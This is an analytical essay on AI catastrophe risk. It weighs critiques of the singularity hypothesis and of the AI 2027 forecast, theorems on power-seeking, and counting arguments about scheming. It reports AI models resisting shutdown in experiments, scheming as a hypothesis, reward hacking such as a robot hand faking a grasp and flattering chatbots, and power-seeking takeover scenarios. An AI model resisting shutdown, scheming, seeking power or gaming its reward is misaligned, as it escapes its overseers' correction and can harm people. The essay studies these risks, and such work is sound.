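In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against runaway progress. He accepts that AI may reach roughly human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis that self-improving AI will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude.

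First, he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off, and he gives the example of a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years only by spending far more on research. This is good evidence that β is well above zero. But the feedback equation already includes β, and the dispute is about whether research effort would grow fast enough to outweigh it. The chip industry had to hire every additional researcher, whereas in an AI feedback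 loop, better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues reply that hard-to-automate tasks needn't stop an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough, though they admit that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard. A tenfold speed-up that then levels off isn't a singularity, but it would still compress a decade of progress into a year.

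His fourth reason is that physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, eventually stop growth. Ord accepts that some limit probably exists. But if it is far above the present level, AI could improve enormously before reaching it.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, and he says nobody has offered a plausible measure by which intelligence has grown faster. But the chess example depends on the scale, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds.

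METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now has a candidate for the measure he asked for. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. Compute for training leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, so on this measure, performance nearly kept pace. But a time horizon may not measure intelligence, since METR's tasks mostly involve software and research.

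Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises the arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was somewhat more able than the average person and helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. The recent estimates are better evidence, but they too come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

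### The AI 2027 model

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group presented that year as plausible, not as its median forecast. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Alongside the story, the group published a quantitative model of when to expect "superhuman coders", AI systems that do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

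One version of the model extended METR's time horizons into the future. It used a stricter horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and started from 15 minutes. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and his colleague Nikola, each gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

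To see what this means, suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

| Doublings | Time if each takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months | 256 hours |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months | About 130 years of full-time work |
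| 30 | 120 months | 38 months | About 134,000 years of full-time work |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months | Infinite |

The feedback equation produces the same kind of curve when λ exceeds β by about 0.15. But the forecasters assumed this curve before accounting for AI speeding up research. They added that effect separately, to both the exponential and the superexponential curve.

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal points out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The forecasters' central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, and the original model treated a 10% reduction as certain. Together these put the date 45 months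 after the start, whatever AI can do today. When someone changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, the most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. A forecast that changes so little can't depend much on AI's current abilities.

Titotal also found the reasons for the curve weak. One was that companies had started to release models sooner after training them, but this would make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the argument. Another reason was that METR's horizons had doubled faster in 2024 and 2025, but that could have been a temporary burst, and even a lasting change wouldn't favour this curve over others.

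The most substantial reason was that longer tasks may require few additional skills. Someone who can manage a year-long project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. Titotal doubted this, because training data contain many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland replied that the argument is strongest for very long tasks. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This intuition is reasonable, but it doesn't establish much about when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be. Lifland conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

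The fit to past data doesn't settle the matter either. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The model's assumptions about AI helping with research fitted the past badly. Run backwards, they implied that AI assistance made progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Nikola's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

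Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely misrepresented their model. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and said their model was the least bad one available. Lifland added that even someone confident that horizon growth wouldn't speed up by itself should give superhuman coders by that date more than a 10% chance, if they accepted the rest of the model.

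Commenters disagreed about how much it matters that the model is the least bad one. Ben West asked which better model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight. Lewis's suggestion fits the evidence better, because the superexponential curve mostly reflected its authors' judgement, which may be good but isn't improved by running thousands of simulations.

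The group has revised its forecasts several times. By June 2025, Lifland had updated the model to treat the 10% as uncertain. This version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for its two methods and a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In December 2025, the group released a rebuilt model with later dates than the original. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. On the original superexponential curve, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.3 months after a year.

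### Evidence from task horizons and automated research

Other readings of METR's data suggest more acceleration. Horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The shorter periods contain fewer models, though, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested by then was already at that limit. So METR can't yet test Lifland's argument on the very long tasks where he thinks it is strongest.

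A rising horizon doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress. In one estimate that Tadepalli uses, 46% of the growth comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before any acceleration is visible. This is a reason to look directly at how much AI contributes to AI research.

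Anthropic has published the most striking figures. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic hasn't published the categories or the individual ratings, which it made using its own models.

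Even if the figure is right, it measures how much research work is automated, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their current speed, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times faster. Small effects now could therefore be followed by large ones later, but only if AI can take over the difficult remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), sees no improvement in OpenAI's models on real research tasks.

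Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. In a survey they use, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. By then, the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers also think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

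This is the best direct evidence against a runaway process at present, but 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have averaged about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also describe how a loop might accelerate and then stall, for example if AI rapidly improved the parts of the work that are easy to check but made little difference to the rest.

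### What unreliable models leave open

Showing that a model is unreliable removes a reason to trust its forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Titotal drew six curves that could arguably fit METR's data, and they put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. Titotal was nonetheless confident that a runaway process based on software alone wouldn't work. The faults in *AI 2027* don't establish that conclusion, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results leave the question open.

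The uncertainty remains large even without runaway progress. Suppose the best model's horizon is 16 hours and keeps doubling every 131 days. In three years, it will be more than 5,000 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work. If compute instead stops growing, and only the 46% of growth from better algorithms continues, the horizon will be about 230 hours after three years, or roughly six weeks of work. These are simple extrapolations of a limited measure, but neither involves a feedback loop, and they differ by a factor of more than 20.

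The reliability of these models matters more for estimates of speed and dates than for the rest of the argument for catastrophe. The feedback equation has no term for what AI systems want, and a system could come to have unintended goals after ten years of steady progress or ten months of runaway progress. Speed is indirectly connected to goals, since companies that automate research quickly may supervise it less, and Ord warns that a misaligned system could deliberately corrupt its successors. But faster progress mainly reduces the time people have to notice problems and correct them.

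In a hypothetical case, someone who expects a runaway process might raise Carlsmith's figure for Disempowerment from 40% to 60%, which increases the total risk from 5.1% to 7.7%. If titotal then persuades them that the forecast was worthless, they have reason to go back to 5.1%. To go much lower, they would need evidence that people could handle AI progress at its present speed.

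## Whether AI systems would seek extreme power

Carlsmith's argument requires that AI systems seek power over people, no matter how quickly they become able to get it. The usual reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will try to gain it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks the rest of the argument has large gaps. His objection is partial because some AI systems could seek extreme power even if no general argument shows that most would.

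### Three claims about power

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity.

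Goal Realization is hard to deny, but Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies this to survival. Staying switched on might help an AI system with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Predicting what it will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

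Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to defend, because it specifies how much power agents would pursue. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Anyone who tried would probably fail, but Thorstad thinks most people also find the prospect unappealing.

The usual reply is that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't share these scruples. Like Grace, Thorstad answers that slight misalignment isn't enough. The argument works only if AI systems hardly mind disempowering people, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. He thinks the known cases of training gone wrong fall far short of this, and many involve very simple systems.

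He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would act when it had something to gain.

### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result. It examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions, using a model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

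Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so it goes to the final state with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters of these reward functions. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown under 99% of the corresponding reward functions.

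The theorem extends this to any set of rewards and to much more complicated environments. Suppose one action gives access to everything that another offers, apart from differences in labelling, and perhaps to more besides. Then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many permutations of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. (A permutation keeps the same numbers but changes which state gets which.)

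Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average. The best of *n* rooms is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the corridor with three rooms is worth 3/4. By this definition, a robot that avoids shutdown is seeking power.

The result also applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops at a final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

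Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so some permutations of a reward function are more likely than others.

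### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad calls his first challenge premise shifting. The claim to be proved is that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would help answer someone who says people could simply switch off an AI system that was trying to take over. It doesn't show that the system would try to take over.

Thorstad thinks much more support is needed for the claim that agents would keep their options open by taking as many resources as possible, and that people would lose out. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Power in Turner's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent can seek it for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

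His second challenge, threat durability, is that designers might be able to remove the danger easily. Suppose they replace the robot's single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can move around in but not leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 100 Dreamland states and three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland under 100 of every 103 permutations. By the theorem's reasoning, most robots would go there, so designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland.

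Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sophisticated agent would disregard the added states, because all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But this reply also undermines the original argument. If adding a hundred similar states makes no difference to what the agent does, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

This is a convincing objection to counting states, but a less convincing reason to think that AI systems would accept shutdown. A robot that wants to clean a house can't do so from Dreamland or when it is switched off, so it has the same reason to avoid both. But that reason depends on what the robot wants, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore.

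Thorstad's third challenge is that permutations of a robot's rewards are "motivationally inert". A robot that assigns its highest reward to shutdown will shut down, whatever it would have done if its rewards were rearranged. The permutations matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the first at 1 and the second at −100. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because he didn't get his values at random. He thinks a superintelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data wouldn't get its values that way either.

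The comparison counts against treating the theorem as a forecast. But it assumes that training would shape an AI system roughly as genes and upbringing shaped Thorstad, and many people who worry about misalignment dispute that assumption.

### Counting arguments

The same problem affects less formal versions of the argument. People sometimes say that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an advanced AI system will probably have a dangerous one. In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel compared this to an argument about aeroplane windows. Flying with a window open could kill the passengers, and only one combination of open and closed windows has them all closed, so most possible planes are deadly. With ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations have at least one open, but passengers are safe because nobody picks the combination at random.

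*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a more detailed case against an argument that Carlsmith discusses in a later report about scheming, where an AI system pretends to be aligned while planning to gain power for its own ends. According to this argument, a system that behaves well in training for the right reasons needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

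Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails for ordinary machine learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but it learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

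Ordinary training finds networks that do well on new data, even though networks that do badly also exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these were very similar to the good networks.

According to Belrose and Pope, counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided. The probability that a die shows a three is one in six if each face is a possibility, but one in two if the possibilities are "three" and "not three". Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system's goals are separate parts that training could fill with almost anything. They see a goal as just a convenient description of a pattern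 of behaviour, so they think people can learn about an AI system's goals by studying the behaviour in its training data.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found another version of the argument more persuasive. In this version, training seems able to produce a schemer in lots of ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why it won't happen. Belrose and Pope reply that people could have said the same about networks that memorise their training data and learn nothing general.

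But the addition example only shows that training doesn't select at random. It could still select goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Training had given it a goal that was closely connected with success but wasn't the intended one. Thorstad points out that this is a small mistake in a simple system, but it shows why success in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

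Belrose and Pope conclude that, without indifference reasoning, there is very little reason to worry about scheming. This is stronger than their main argument allows, because counting goals can't establish a low probability of scheming any more than a high one. They also offer some direct evidence, such as the tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This kind of evidence is more useful than counting goals, but it falls far short of an estimate of how future systems will behave.

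### How goal-directed a useful system has to be

Grace doubts that useful AI systems will pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to work. The strongest kind of goal-directedness is utility maximisation, which means always choosing whatever does best by a fixed measure of value. A utility maximiser has reason to control anything that affects the outcome. But nothing in the real world can do all the necessary calculations, so Grace says people and machines are at best "pseudo-agents".

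Pseudo-agents vary widely. A thermostat pushes a room towards a certain temperature, and a better one might also open the windows. An extreme system might buy research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep the room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks many useful systems could be closer to the ordinary thermostat. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as going north when it is in the hallway. It would do the job reliably without looking for surprising new ways to do it.

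Companies have some reason to want goal-directed AI systems, because systems that make their own plans save labour. But if strongly goal-directed systems tend to cause expensive surprises, companies also have a reason to avoid them. Grace notes that employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI system built to make Walmart profitable might forecast demand and plan strategy without considering how to manipulate everyone's minds. Many goals are also short-term. Someone trying to win a timed game of chess, for example, has no reason to save up for chess lessons during the game.

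Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that a system doesn't have to maximise anything to seek power dangerously. If training rewards habits that lead to success, some of those habits may involve gaining resources or avoiding interference. They also expect advanced systems to be able to plan, because planning helps with many tasks. A system that can plan can work out that power would be useful.

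This reply has become stronger since 2022, when Grace's examples of AI products were GPT and DALL-E, which turn a request into text or an image. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has risen steeply since then, and long tasks usually require planning. But a system could plan a long software project without wanting unlimited control over the world, and Grace's question of how much goal-directedness is dangerous remains open.

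### Gallow's limits and the question of degree

A perfectly rational agent might also have less reason to seek power than people assume. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random. He finds that rationality biases its choices only towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and choosing actions that give it more choices later.

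The first bias arises because a gamble's value is an average, and averages are rarely extreme. Suppose Sia can have A for certain, B for certain, or an even chance of C or D, and she values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The gamble is her best option 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

A bias towards having more choices might favour power, but early actions that lead to many later choices can also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would win in a particular decision. His result is a good reason not to treat everything on Bostrom's list of useful means as equally well supported. Even the desire to keep one's goals is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require it.

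Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that most of Gallow's analysis concerns single decisions, but a dangerous bid for power would probably involve a long series of them.

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary of Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, extreme power generally doesn't serve a goal better than moderate power does. Taking over the world also has drawbacks, and an AI system might get better results from methods suited to its particular task.

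They answer that this depends on the goal. An agent that wants to "have fun tonight" has little use for an empire, but one that wants to "maximise pleasure", with no limit in time or space, might have a use for one. They add that a sufficiently superior system could take over with little effort and might pursue power alongside more direct methods, just as people who know that drinking water matters most for survival still look after their health in other ways. These replies are reasonable for systems with open-ended goals and overwhelming abilities, but much less convincing for a system that has a limited task and could easily fail.

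### Tarsney's case for power-seeking

The strongest defence of the premise is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and tries to supply one.

Tarsney considers an agent with randomly chosen preferences over possible outcomes. No outcome is favored in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. It always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

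Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. In a weak position, it can make any one of them 50% likely, with the other two at 25% each. In a strong position, it can make any one of them 90% likely, with the other two at 5% each. Whatever the agent prefers, it does better in the strong position. Tarsney proves that when one position expands the possibilities in every direction like this, a random agent is practically certain to choose it.

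The agent will also take risks to reach a strong position. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the weak position is worth 0.5 and the strong one 0.9. It would give up the weak position for a gamble with up to a 44% chance of a worthless outcome and otherwise a move to the strong position.

Tarsney thinks this explains why survival, information and resources are so widely useful, since each tends to expand what an agent can bring about. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will probably choose. Suppose one position lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes in each position.

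| The agent's preferences | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can raise one outcome to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two outcomes and dislikes one | 100% | 80% |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes two | 50% | 60% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't tell which position gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind of agent it is. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so Tarsney concedes that instrumental convergence may predict little about them.

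The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent would probably be tempted to seek it unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose a lot by trying. The argument is much weaker in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope to get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. The earlier dispute about sudden jumps therefore matters here too, because a system is more likely to have such an opportunity if it is far ahead of every rival.

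Tarsney's proof doesn't show that AI systems would want to disempower people. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Power is more competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has no aversion to power-seeking as such, and he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals. Thorstad could accept all of Tarsney's theorems and still deny Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

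### Evidence from shutdown experiments

Experimental results so far are hard to interpret, though experiments might seem a better guide than theorems about random agents. In one test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail, thirteen AI models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

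The rates of shutdown resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

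Thorstad reasonably concludes that the shutdown experiment is weak evidence for catastrophic behaviour. The models had a task to finish, and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. None of them could have caused serious harm. But the experiment shows that a system can resist shutdown without anyone training it to, and that a plain instruction doesn't always stop it.

### How far the premise falls

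The critics have shown that the general argument for power-seeking is incomplete, but this doesn't imply that power-seeking is unlikely. Tarsney makes this point about Gallow and Thorstad. He calls their arguments "primarily negative" because Gallow and Thorstad find too little support for the premise but don't claim to show that it is false.

Thorstad may also demand a stronger claim than the case for catastrophe requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise needs only some deployed systems to cause great damage by seeking power. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. Real systems aren't independent, especially when they are copies of the same model, and one power-seeking system might not gain much power. Even so, power-seeking doesn't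 have to be typical of AI systems to be dangerous.

To see what losing the general argument might do to an estimate, suppose someone gives Power-Seeking Carlsmith's figure of 65%. They are 80% confident that the argument from instrumental convergence works. If it does, they think the premise is 75% likely, and if it doesn't, they still think it is 25% likely. Training might go wrong in a particular system, for example, or a developer might give one an open-ended goal. The calculation is:

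0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

If Thorstad convinces a reader that the instrumental convergence argument fails, the reader's probability for Power-Seeking should fall to 25%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total risk falls from 5.1% to 2.0%. Alignment Difficulty also depends partly on instrumental convergence, because one reason to expect difficulty is that power is useful for most goals people might give an AI system. If the reader halves the probability of that premise too, the total risk falls to 1.0%.

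These numbers are invented, and someone who relied more heavily on instrumental convergence would have to lower their estimate further. But as with Alignment Difficulty, the estimate would have to fall to about 1.3% to bring Carlsmith's total down to one in a thousand. Justifying a figure that low would take good evidence that training reliably produces systems that don't want extreme power, not just gaps in the general argument.

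## Whether ordinary training makes AI goals safe enough

Training shapes an AI system's goals, so the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on which goals it produces. An optimistic view, often called alignment by default, is that the methods companies already use will produce goals close enough to the intended ones. If so, Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty premise is much less likely to be true than his estimate of 40%.

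The argument is that a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and can't do this well without picking up concepts such as honesty, cruelty and keeping a promise. Developers then reward the behaviour they want, which may take little data because the model already has the concepts. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, points to models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow task, such as answering questions in English, and then also followed instructions about programming or in other languages.

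After release, users find faults and developers correct them in the next version. Customers also give developers a reason to fix faults, since few companies would pay for an accounting assistant that ignores its instructions. But customers only punish faults that they notice and that hurt them, so an assistant that flatters its users, or harms someone else on their behalf, can sell very well.

### How close is close enough

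Grace argues that small differences in values need not be catastrophic. If she is right, developers have a wider range of safe enough systems to aim for. She thinks this range also includes some systems with bad values that behave acceptably because it is in their interest, as evil people do most of the time. She expects fewer very capable systems to fall into this group.

Grace calls the distance between the intended values and the learned ones *d*. She thinks *d* could be very small, as long as training doesn't accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share the intended goals. More data makes *d* smaller. People may also learn many of their values from examples, so their values probably differ from each other for similar reasons. Developers could make AI training more accurate than human upbringing.

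Grace's main illustration is faces, which she uses to answer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. He had argued that if a designer left out one component, such as boredom, an AI system might fill the future with a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face either, but image generators don't leave out noses. Almost all the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces look normal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, but systems that learn from data make different mistakes.

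Nate Soares replied that AI systems can work out what a face is, but the image a system rates as most face-like doesn't look human. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. A learned measure of happiness might be accurate for every life anyone has lived and still give its highest score to something nobody would want.

Defenders of the analogy answer that systems can be useful without pushing a learned measure to its maximum. A face generator asked for its single most typical face produces an ordinary one. This is a fair answer for systems that mostly imitate, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. This does push systems towards high scores.

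Soares also asked whether developers can aim a system at a human concept once the system has learned it. A con artist, for example, can understand honesty very well without being honest. Grace's example of faces is good evidence that AI systems can learn what people value, but alignment by default also requires the systems to act on those values.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Researchers distinguish two ways training can produce the wrong goals. In the first, reward misspecification, the reward itself favours something the developers didn't want. A comment on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an early experiment in which people graded a simulated robot hand on holding a ball. The hand learned to make it look as if it was holding the ball, which was easier, and the graders couldn't tell the difference. A more familiar case is chatbots that flatter their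 users because the people who rated their answers rewarded agreement more than developers had expected.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

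Critics of the standard argument expect both problems to shrink as AI improves. Better models can help people grade, and they interpret their developers' intentions more accurately. More varied training also distinguishes between goals that used to produce the same behavior. In OpenAI's 2018 CoinRun experiment, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on unfamiliar levels, and agents given a new level every time did best. But the experiment measured how well the agents played, not which goal they had learned.

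Others expect the problems to return because some situations can't appear in training. Developers can move a coin, but they can't safely give a system control of an army to see what it does. The online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates this worry with a system that replaces people with puppets that praise it for being helpful. Developers could not have penalised this in training because no system there was able to do it. A more capable system can also find flaws in its reward that a weaker one would miss, so better grading may only offset this advantage.

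### The evolution analogy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception. Once contraception was available, the desires that evolution had produced no longer reliably led people to have more descendants. An AI system that follows instructions in training might likewise do something quite different when it gains new options.

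*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls this a weak analogy, because people still care about something close to what evolution selected for, even with many new options. Most still want children, and many want their own rather than going to a sperm bank to find a genetically superior father.

This reply is only partly convincing. If men cared about leaving descendants as such, they would compete to donate to sperm banks. Birth rates in most rich countries are also too low to keep the population steady. Wanting two children and a comfortable life partly fits evolution's standard but falls well short of it. The analogy does have another weakness, though. Evolution couldn't put people in new surroundings, notice that they used contraception and adjust their desires before the next generation, whereas developers can do something like this with AI models.

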